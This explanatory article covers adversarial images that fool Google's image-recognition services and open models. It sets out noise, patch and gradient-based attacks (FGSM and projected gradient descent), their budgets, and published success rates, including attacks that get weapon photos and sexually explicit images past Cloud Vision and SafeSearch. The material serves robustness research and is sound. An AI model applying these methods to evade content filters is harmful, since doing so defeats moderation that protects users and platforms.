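# How manipulated images fool Google's image recognition, and why benchmark accuracy does not guarantee robustness

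## What is benchmark accuracy, and what is an adversarial image?

In image recognition, a program names what is in a picture. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered or built to make the program get the name wrong, while people still recognize it easily. Three Google researchers helped discover in 2013 that such images fool neural networks, and since 2017 outside researchers have shown that Google's image services can fail on manipulated pictures. Over the same years, image-recognition models kept improving on the standard tests. The best now label close to 90% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, the field's most quoted test. A model can score well and still fail on manipulated pictures because a test score and resistance to manipulation are different quantities.

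### From a picture to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each number usually runs from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest), as Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) describe in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. A picture 384 pixels square therefore has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 numbers.

An image classifier is a function from that array to one or more labels, usually with scores. In a typical neural network with 1,000 possible labels, the calculation ends in 1,000 raw scores, $z_1$ to $z_{1000}$. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

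$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three labels, cat, dog and teapot, with raw scores of 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for teapot.

Researchers call these percentages confidences, which is slightly misleading. The softmax divides 100% among the labels on the list. Unless the designers add a label for "none of these", a picture of something not on the list has its full 100% divided among wrong labels. The exponential also widens the gaps between scores, so a lead of 10 in raw score becomes a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. A confidence of 99% therefore means that one label is far ahead of the others, not that 99 out of 100 such answers are right.

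Some services score each label separately. For one photograph of an antelope, Hosseini and colleagues got "mammal" at 92%, "gazelle" at 91% and "vertebrate" at 90% from Google's Cloud Vision. The scores total more than 100%, so they cannot be shares from a single softmax.

### What the benchmark score counts

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted under about 21,800 concepts. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the smaller, commonly used version, which was built for a yearly contest that began in 2010. The organisers picked 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds, gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to check whether each photograph showed the intended object. From 2012 the set had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000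 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images not used in training for which the classifier's highest-scoring label matches the recorded one. *MAPS* (2026) lists 77.29% on the validation set for a public copy of Inception-v3, a Google model from 2015. That is 38,645 correct out of 50,000 photographs. The contest mostly used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the recorded label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. The organisers chose it because each photograph has only one recorded label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple.

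Russakovsky and colleagues collected the validation and test photographs with the same procedure as the training photographs, and split them at random. This makes the comparison between models fair. It also means that the score estimates how often a model will be right on other unaltered photographs from the same source.

Progress by this measure was fast. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated human error at 5.1%, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94%, the first published result below that figure. The paper warned that this did not mean machine vision had overtaken human vision at recognising objects in general. The human estimate was based on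 1,500 images, and most of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category was on the list.

Researchers still use ImageNet although its contest has ended. *ViT-5* (2026) calls the 1,000-category version the most widely used benchmark for its kind of model, and reports 86.0% top-1 accuracy after training on ImageNet alone. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a model trained on other, larger image collections and then given only a simple final layer for the ImageNet labels.

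At scores this high, errors in the labels affect the result. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 errors in a sample of 1,500 test images. The validation and test sets came from a random split, so the difference in error rates probably comes from how strictly each team judged the labels, not from the images. If the stricter count is right, someone who named every object correctly would score at most about 88% against the original labels, and a model that scores 89% must be reproducing some of the mistakes.

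### The discovery of 2013

A test set contains one version of each photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined nearly identical versions. Three of the seven authors worked at Google, and the team wanted to understand what networks learn, not to attack them. They took a picture $x$ that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network label $x + r$ as $l$.

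*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a later history of the field, reports that the team expected the search to redraw the object or the background. Instead, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the team's paper as an ostrich. Across 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps out of 255. The search succeeded for every picture the team tried, on every network they studied. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

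A comparison in the paper rules out general fragility as the explanation. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable to people but left accuracy at 51%. The direction of the computed changes caused the damage, and random noise almost never has that direction. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, which researchers call transfer.

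Battista Biggio's group in Cagliari approached the same basic idea from computer security and presented it at a conference in 2013. Spammers had been rewording messages to get past filters for years, and Biggio and Roli date the academic study of such tricks to 2004. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the year of its later online copy) describes the group's attack, which follows the classifier's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input alter the output fastest. In one demonstration, the attack altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier classified it as a "7". In another, it hid malicious PDF files from several detectors, the simplest of which almost always failed after the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords.

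Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it, whereas Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the size of the change and looked for the most damaging image within it. The second approach is more useful for judging security, as Biggio and Roli argue, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

### How much change is allowed

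The limit has a name, the perturbation budget, and a symbol, ε. In the most common version, which *Keep It Real* (2025) uses, an altered image $x'$ is within budget if no single number in the array has moved by more than ε:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Programs often rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why papers write budgets as fractions. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change a value by up to 16 steps on the original scale. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may go down to 234 but only up to 255, because the scale ends there. The limit applies separately to every number in the picture.

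A picture 384 pixels square has 442,368 numbers, and each has up to 33 permitted values. If none of the original numbers is close to 0 or 255, the count of permitted pictures has more than 670,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures look like the original with some faint grain, but benchmark accuracy depends only on the original.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, another Google paper (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), defines adversarial examples as inputs made by applying small but intentionally worst-case changes. Benchmark accuracy is an average over photographs, whereas an attack searches slightly altered versions of one photograph for the one the model handles worst. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack with a stated limit on how much it can change each image. When the limit is zero, robust accuracy equals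 ordinary accuracy. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the limit increases, since a classifier that starts with higher accuracy may also lose it faster.

The budget is a convenient but rough measure of whether people would notice a change. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel would exceed a budget of 16/255 at every sharp edge, though hardly anyone would spot the difference. Other budgets limit the total change across the whole picture, so they permit large changes to a few pixels.

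### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "ostrich" in Szegedy and colleagues' work, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Biggio and Roli call these error-specific and error-generic attacks. The difference matters on ImageNet because an untargeted attack succeeds even if the classifier only mistakes one breed of terrier for another. Getting it to label a terrier as a chosen object, such as a teapot, is much stronger evidence of control.

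Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its internal numbers, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in pictures and read the answers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the same two categories. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) further divides black-box attacks into those that use the model's scores and those that use only its decision. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the strictest case in common use, where the attacker gets only the top label, without a score, from a source such as an online service.

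Even a "black box" attacker knows something about the target model. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its input consists of pixels, and can usually guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. That may be enough to train a surrogate, a stand-in model on which to prepare the attack. In the PDF experiments, attacks prepared on surrogates trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacks made with full knowledge of the detector.

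### Which pictures, and which Google?

News reports about fooled image recognition often fail to distinguish between several kinds of input. The classic adversarial image is a real photograph plus a computed change, like the ostriches. Other photographs have random noise added instead. Hosseini and colleagues used these against Cloud Vision, and the noise is usually visible, though the object stays recognisable. Synthetic patterns don't start from a photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes images that mean nothing to people but that networks assigned to familiar categories with over 99% confidence. Someone can also make or decorate a physical object so that ordinary photographs of it mislead the classifier. This is harder because the attacker doesn't control the background, the lighting or the camera angle. Detecting AI-generated images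 is a different task with its own benchmarks, such as *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026).

"Google's AI" is an equally loose phrase. It can mean Inception-v3, an open model with fewer than 25 million parameters that Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). Anyone can download it, so attackers have white-box access, and its ImageNet accuracy is public.

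"Google's image recognition" can also mean Cloud Vision, a paid service that returns labels with scores. Google keeps the model on its own computers. When Hosseini and colleagues tested the service in April 2017, they did not know what data the model was trained on or the full list of labels it could return. We therefore can't infer Cloud Vision's accuracy from Inception-v3's ImageNet score, and an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

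Since the arrival of chatbots, "Google's image recognition" often means Gemini, a multimodal model that takes images and text together and answers in text. Gemini has no fixed list of 1,000 labels, but researchers can still test models of its type on ImageNet, as *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) does. The scores need careful interpretation because they depend on the quality of the labels. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the original labels with corrected ones, the accuracy of multimodal models rose by 5–6%, compared with at most 1.2% for models trained conventionally on labelled images.

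## What happened when researchers tested Google's image services?

Researchers began testing Google's image services in March 2017 and have kept finding pictures that make them fail. Some of these pictures have thick, visible speckles, while in others no colour value differs from the original by more than 12 steps out of 255. The reported success rates range from about 1% to 100%, but they measure such different things that we can't use them to judge whether Google's services have become harder to fool.

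### Photographs inserted into videos

The first test was of Cloud Video Intelligence, a service Google announced in March 2017 that labels a whole video and each shot in it. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, took three sample videos from the service's demonstration website and checked that it labelled them accurately. A film of animals, for example, got "Animal", "Wildlife" and "Zoo". They then inserted a photograph into each video once every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at a typical frame rate. They did this with photographs of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop in turn.

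In all 12 combinations, the labels for the whole video described the inserted photograph. When it showed the car, the top label for every video was "Audi", with 98% confidence. When it showed the food, the top label was "Pasta" or "Noodle", with 99% confidence. The labels for individual shots were harder to replace, but inserting one photograph per second was enough to change all of them.

The inserted photographs were unaltered, unlike adversarial images, and the service labelled them sensibly. It failed because it ignored the other 49 frames in every 50. It most likely examined only a small sample of frames, which would also explain why the researchers said the photographs had to go "in appropriate places". They call the change hardly noticeable but did not test it on viewers, who might well notice an unrelated picture that appears for a twenty-fifth of a second every two seconds.

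### Random noise

On 7 April 2017 the same team turned to still pictures and Cloud Vision, again through a demonstration website. Hosseini and colleagues added impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes randomly chosen colour values to one end of the scale. If $x$ is the original value and $p$ is the noise density, the new value is

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 255 & \text{with probability } p/2 \end{cases}$$

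The team started with a density of 5% for each picture and raised it in steps of 5% until the attack succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the service returned completely different labels for an ordinary photograph, no longer detected a face, or could no longer read the words in an image of text.

Fooling the service took an average noise density of 14.25% across 100 ImageNet photographs, and never more than 35%. The service labelled a teapot "Biology" at 10% noise and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. It changed its label for a house from "Property" to "Ecosystem" at 15%. It confused the airplane with another object, but "Biology" and "Ecosystem" are so vague that they suggest it found no object at all in the other two images.

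Fooling the service on faces took more noise, with an average density of 23.8% across 40 portraits, half of women and half of men. In the one picture of text the team reports, the service could not read the text at 35% noise. The team also reports similar results with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount.

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random noise does far less damage than a computed change of the same size. The Cloud Vision result is consistent with that, because impulse noise makes much larger changes than adversarial images typically do. It sets a colour value to 0 or 255, so a value of 120 changes by 120 or 135, while a budget of 16/255 would allow a change of at most 16. If the noise strikes each of a pixel's three colour values independently, it also affects a larger share of pixels than the stated density. A density of 14.25% would leave about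 37% of pixels with at least one wrong value ($1 - 0.8575^3 \approx 0.37$). The team judged that the objects remained easy to recognise.

The University of Washington's press release, *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis* (2017), refers to "a small amount of noise", which sounds milder than the paper's "sufficient noise". The release also says the video test was on Cloud Vision, but it was on Cloud Video Intelligence. Its three examples, the teapot, the house and the airplane, match the paper.

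The result was worrying because the attack required no knowledge of Google's model and no calculation to choose the noise. Anyone with basic image software could do it, and the researchers pointed out that people might use it to get inappropriate pictures past a filter.

### The noise filter

Hosseini and colleagues also proposed filtering out the noise. Neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph usually have similar values, so an isolated pixel with a value of 0 or 255 stands out, and a filter can replace it with a weighted average of the values around it. The team ran its noisy photographs and portraits through such a filter, used a separate smoothing filter for Gaussian noise, and sent the results back to Cloud Vision.

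The service then returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. It again detected the faces, with the same attributes, and read the text. Google could therefore have put a filter in front of its model without retraining it, which is an advantage for a large service.

The evidence for the filter is weaker than the evidence for the attack, though. The team's only measure of how well it worked is the phrase "mostly the same." They chose the filter to suit the noise they had added, while a real service would have to handle any image it received. They also report no measurements of how filtering affects clean pictures, and smoothing can erase fine detail. They did not try noise designed to survive the filter.

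### The skiers and the guns

In December 2017, four members of LabSix, a group at MIT, showed that they could choose which wrong label Google's Cloud Vision service gave an image. Their preprint, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), contains two demonstrations on the service. The group also made a 3D-printed turtle that fooled an open Google model, though not Google's service.

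In one test, researchers took a photograph of skiers, which Google's Cloud Vision had correctly labelled with terms such as "skiing", and tried to make the service label it "dog". Cloud Vision returned scores for at most ten labels per picture, and "dog" was not among those for the skiers, so the researchers could not see whether a small change had brought the picture closer to "dog". They therefore started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to resemble the photograph of the skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels.

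The final picture looked like the skiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the work, shows that the service labelled it "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%, followed by "Snow" at 84%, "Arctic" at 70% and "Winter" at 67%. The service still labelled the scenery correctly, but it reported a dog instead of skiing.

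The other demonstration was an untargeted attack using a photograph of guns, which had correct labels such as "weapon" and "firearm". Ilyas and colleagues lowered the highest score among labels close in meaning to "gun" until no such label remained.

Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255. That is over one and a half times the common limit of 16/255.

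Each demonstration used one photograph, so neither gives a success rate for Cloud Vision. The high success rates in the papers are for Inception-v3, Google's open model. With full access to its scores, Ilyas and colleagues got it to return a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 test images, at half the budget. The published version includes the skiers example but not the guns.

It also calls the skiers example the first targeted attack on Cloud Vision, and distinguishes it from earlier work on another Google product, the Cloud Prediction API. Customers trained that service on their own data, and the earlier attackers had used small datasets such as handwritten digits. Fooling it was therefore little evidence about the robustness of Google's own image recognition.

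In the Fortune article *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, Morris (2017) reported that Cloud Vision had labeled a photo of four machine guns as a probable helicopter. The researchers described their only goal as removing the gun labels, so the helicopter was just what the service returned instead. Their image of skiers is better evidence that they could control the service's output.

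Morris also describes the changes as imperceptible to humans. The researchers did not test this with viewers, and a shift of up to 25 steps can be visible in smooth areas such as snow or sky. The article's comparison with brute-force password guessing is also slightly inaccurate. Someone guessing a password learns only whether each guess is right, while the researchers could use Cloud Vision's scores to see whether each change had helped. Morris is careful on other points, noting that the work had not yet completed peer review and that altering a digital picture is easier than deceiving a self-driving car.

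### From demonstrations to success rates

Larger tests were expensive because Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 calls. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) estimated that some existing methods cost up to $150 per picture. Their own method, SimBA, makes a small random change to the picture, keeps the change if it moves the scores toward the attacker's goal, and repeats.

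Researchers tested an attack on Google's image service using 50 random pictures. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the service's original top three labels. Close to 70% of the attacks succeeded within 5,000 calls per picture, which cost $7.50 per picture. The most efficient older method they could find succeeded 25% of the time with the same number of calls.

In their printed example of a successful attack, Cloud Vision originally labelled a picture of camera equipment "Camera Accessory" (87%), "Product" (82%) and "Hardware" (67%), but also "Gun" (61%) and "Weapon" (53%). The attack moved these two wrong labels to the top of the list, both at 94%. The accurate label "Optical Instrument" remained, at 59%.

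Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, also tested 50 pictures and used the same rule about the top three labels, but limited the change to 16/255. They succeeded on 84% of the pictures, with an average of 314 calls per success. In one example, the service's top three labels for a photograph all concerned pandas, with scores above 95%, but no panda label remained after the attack.

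By 2022 attacks needed far fewer calls to the service. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) used 20 open models to alter images, and used Cloud Vision's answers only to adjust each model's weight. They chose 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly and allowed changes of up to 12/255. The top label changed for 91% of them, after an average of 2.9 calls. An earlier method had needed 8 calls under the same limit.

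At Google's 2019 price, 2.9 calls cost less than half a cent. Most of the work was done on the attacker's own computer, where preparing one candidate picture with 20 models took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card. A limit on calls would therefore have hardly hindered this attack, though it would have seriously hindered SimBA.

### Changes that need no calculation

Other researchers used only alterations that anyone could make. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, compared the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller image-recognition company. They first sent each service 100 unaltered photographs of cats and 100 of other animals. Google and Amazon each labelled 197 of the 200 correctly, Clarifai 195 and Microsoft 156.

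They then altered the cat photographs by adding Gaussian noise, adding salt-and-pepper noise, rotating them, or reducing them to a single colour or to grey. An attack succeeded if the top label was no longer "cat". Both kinds of noise fooled the Google, Microsoft and Clarifai services almost every time. Amazon's service still labelled more than half of the altered pictures correctly, and Goodman and Wei guess that Amazon had put more work into cleaning up images before classifying them.

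Google and Amazon both scored 197 out of 200 on clean pictures. Those scores did not predict that noise would defeat one service almost completely and the other only about half the time.

Salt-and-pepper noise still fooled Google's service two years after Hosseini and colleagues had recommended a filter in 2017, so Google had apparently not added one, or not one that worked. Goodman and Wei used noise densities of only 1% to 4%, well below the 2017 average of 14.25%, but this does not mean the service had got worse, because they defined failure more loosely. They would count a noisy cat labeled "mammal" as a failure, while the 2017 team required completely different labels.

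Goodman and Wei's fifth alteration blended the cat photograph with a busy background image. It succeeded more than 98% of the time across the four services, and almost always when the cat contributed only 10% to 20% of the mixture. I give this result less weight because a label that describes the background is arguably correct when the background makes up most of the picture.

In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, Borkar and Chen (2021) used a free website to lay semi-transparent white patches over photographs of weapons. They strengthened the effect until the image service missed or mislabelled the weapon, while keeping the weapon clear to a human viewer. In one case, Google's Cloud Vision returned the label "hat". The method worked on 36% of attempts against Google and 52% against Microsoft.

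The researchers also found the opposite failure when they wrote words into 40 pictures in nearly the same colour as the background. In 90% of the pictures, people who looked only briefly missed the words, but Cloud Vision's text reader found them.

### Why the rates show no trend

Side by side, the results look as if they ought to say whether Google's service improved:

| Test of Cloud Vision | Pictures | Change | What counted as success | Result |
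|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | 100 photographs | Random noise, density up to 35% | Completely different labels | 100%, at an average density of 14.25% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2017 | 1 photograph of guns | ε = 0.1 | No gun-related label left | Succeeded |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | 1 photograph of skiers | ε = 0.1 | Labelled as "dog" | Succeeded |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | 50 pictures | Small steps, no stated limit per colour value | Original top three labels gone | About 70% within 5,000 calls |
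| Goodman and Wei, 2019 | 100 photographs of cats | Noise | Top label not "cat" | About 100% |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 50 pictures | 16/255 | Original top three labels gone | 84%, 314 calls per success |
| Borkar and Chen, 2021 | Photographs of weapons | Semi-transparent patches | Weapon missed or mislabelled | 36% |
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | 100 photographs, all labelled correctly at first | 12/255 | Any change of the top label | 91%, 2.9 calls on average |

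The biggest problem is the success column, because the papers define success differently. Suppose a service labels a photograph of a horse "mammal" at 92%, "horse" at 91% and "vertebrate" at 90%. If an attack lowers only "mammal", by two points, "horse" moves to the top. Cai and colleagues would count that as a success, although all three labels are still correct. Guo and colleagues would count it only if all three labels disappeared. Even then, Hosseini and colleagues would continue the attack if the service still returned a label like "livestock". In Guo and colleagues' camera example, "Optical Instrument" was still on the list, so the attack passed their test but would have failed Hosseini and colleagues' stricter 2017 test.

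An attack that meets the strictest of these rules also meets the looser ones, so a looser rule can raise the success rate but not lower it. The 91% success rate from 2022 might be much lower under the 2017 rule, but nobody has published the converted figure.

The numbers of calls are also hard to compare. Hosseini and colleagues raised the noise by 5% at a time, so an average density of 14.25% means they sent an average of 2.85 noisy versions of each photograph. That is almost the same as the 2.9 calls in 2022, but Hosseini and colleagues used a stricter rule. The main advance in 2022 was that the picture had to change less.

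Only two of the tests, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, used the same rule on the same number of pictures, and their results of 70% and 84% don't clearly differ. With 50 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 81% for the lower figure and 71% to 92% for the higher one. Any real difference may come from the attack rather than the service. On ResNet-50, an open model that stays the same between tests, Li and colleagues' method needed an average of 430 calls per success, against 604 for a version of SimBA.

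Google can also change its model at any time, and outsiders have no way to check. Measuring a trend would require running the same attack on the same pictures every year, under the same rule, and none of these teams did that.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026, and Google's response

Researchers still use Cloud Vision to show that a new attack works outside the laboratory, but usually only in a brief demonstration. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports attacks that lowered the correct label's score, sometimes to zero, and gives examples instead of a success rate. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) presents a few targeted images, all of which the service labelled as the attackers wanted. It labelled one "American lobster" with a score of 0.89. An existing attack, tested for comparison, succeeded in only one case, where the service labelled a strawberry as a "tench", a kind of fish.

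The most substantial recent test concerns a different feature of Cloud Vision, SafeSearch, which rates how likely a picture is to contain adult, violent or other sensitive material. Hosseini and colleagues had worried about this kind of filter in 2017. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) compared SafeSearch with the equivalent services from Amazon and OpenAI on a sample of 1,000 sexually explicit images. They took the pictures that each service flagged when unaltered and counted how many it passed as safe after a simple change.

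Fixed colour changes got between 0.8% and 6.3% of the flagged pictures past Google's filter. For each change, Google's rate was the lowest of the three companies, while OpenAI's reached 8% and Amazon's 44%. Noise and blur also got pictures past all three companies' filters, and did so more often as the researchers allowed stronger changes.

This result doesn't prove that Google has fixed the problem. Deciding whether a picture is explicit is a different task from naming its contents, and a filter can err on the side of caution, which a labelling service can't. The ranking of the companies also depends on the test. Amazon did far better than Google on noisy cat images in 2019, but far worse here. Still, a failure rate of a few per cent on 1,000 images is more useful evidence about a working service than another single misclassified picture.

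Google appears never to have responded publicly to any of these tests. Morris wrote in 2017 that Google and other large technology firms were working on the problem, but quoted nobody from Google and named no specific measures.

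## How is an image that fools a classifier made?

To make an adversarial image, an attacker works out, for each of the numbers that encode a picture, whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier's answer worse. The attacker then changes every number slightly in that direction. Each change has almost no effect alone, but a typical picture contains more than 100,000 numbers, so together the changes can add up to a wrong answer. An attacker who has the model can calculate the directions exactly, but one who can only send pictures to a service has to estimate them from its answers, or calculate them on a different model and hope they still work.

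### The gradient of the loss

Neural networks learn by reducing a number called the loss, which is low when the answer is right and high when it is wrong. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the confidence in the correct label $y$. In the earlier three-label example, the classifier gave "cat" a confidence of 86.7%, so the loss is 0.14 if the picture does show a cat. If that confidence fell to 10%, the loss would rise to 2.30.

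The loss depends on the picture, $x$, and on the network's weights, $\theta$. During training, a program calculates how the loss would change if each of these internal numbers changed slightly, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and does the same calculation for the pixel values, to increase the loss. The attacker's calculation gives the gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, a list with one entry for every number in the picture. An entry of 0.3 means that a tiny increase in that number raises the loss by 0.3 times that increase. A negative entry means that the attacker should lower the number instead.

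Backpropagation, the procedure that makes training practical, computes every entry of the gradient in one backward pass through the network. Finding how to change a picture's 150,000 numbers to mislead the classifier therefore takes little more computation than classifying the picture a few times.

### The fast gradient sign method

To find the smallest change that worked, Szegedy and colleagues ran a general-purpose optimiser repeatedly, with different balances between a small change and a low loss for the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with a single gradient calculation, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

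$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose three pixel values are 120, 85 and 200, their gradient entries are 0.3, −0.02 and 0.001, and the budget lets each value change by at most 1. The new values are 121, 84 and 201. The third value changes as much as the first, although its effect is 300 times weaker, because changing it doesn't reduce how far the first can move.

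This version of the attack is untargeted, since it only makes the correct label less likely. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to change the label that GoogLeNet, a Google network from 2014, gave a photograph. They changed each pixel value by no more than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255, which would be glaring in a photograph, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

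### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The gradient of this score is the list of weights. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, every change increases the score. If each of the $n$ values changes by the full budget ε and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

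A colour picture 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that they run from 0 to 1, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker moves every value by 1/255, a single step. One such move shifts the score by only 0.00004. Together they shift it by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

A shift of 5.9 is large for a raw score. In the three-label example, "cat" had a score of 5, "dog" 3 and "teapot" 1. Adding 5.9 to the "teapot" score raises its confidence from 1.6% to about 85% and lowers the confidence for "cat" from 86.7% to about 13%.

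Now suppose that someone moves every value by the same single step but chooses each direction by tossing a coin. About half the moves push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

This leaves "teapot" at 1.6%. Both pictures differ from the original by one step in every value, but the computed change moves the score 388 times as far. That factor is the square root of the number of values in the picture, 150,528. To match it, random changes would have to move each value by 388 steps, but the scale has only 255. The factor grows with the size of the picture, reaching 665 for one 384 pixels square.

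Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with noise on handwritten digits roughly fits this calculation. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so the factor is 28, and a computed change of 0.06 should do about as much damage as random noise of size 1.7. In the experiment, noise of size 1 did less damage than the computed changes.

The visible speckles that fooled Cloud Vision in 2017 probably worked differently, by covering up useful detail and making the pictures unlike those the model was trained on. In the linear example, speckles at the average density of 14.25% would shift the score of a mid-grey picture by only about 0.7, even though each affected value moves by half the scale.

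Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. For this classifier, the method finds exactly the most damaging change allowed by ε, because the weights are the same for every picture. The pattern of changes did not look like a 3 or a 7 to people.

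### Many small steps

The gradient of a deep network changes as the picture changes, because the network is not one linear formula. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, each valid for a small region of possible pictures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an original picture to its fast-gradient version and found that it crossed many of these pieces, more than a line in a random direction typically does. The paper says this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out exact linearity, but small effects can still add up if most of them keep their direction over a short distance, and the success of the one-step method suggests that they often do.

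The first gradient does not reliably predict the effect of larger changes to an image. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of one ImageNet model, and the label soon became wrong, as expected. Moving it in the opposite direction should have made the correct label more likely, but the label still became wrong much sooner than in a random direction.

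The remedy is to take a small step, calculate the gradient again and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the size of a step, and $\Pi$, the projection, moves any value that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 16 and steps of 4, a pixel value of 120 reaches 136 after four steps if its gradient entry stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 140, but the projection returns it to 136. If the entry becomes negative along the way, the value starts to decrease, which could not happen with a single large step. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step of size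 ε.

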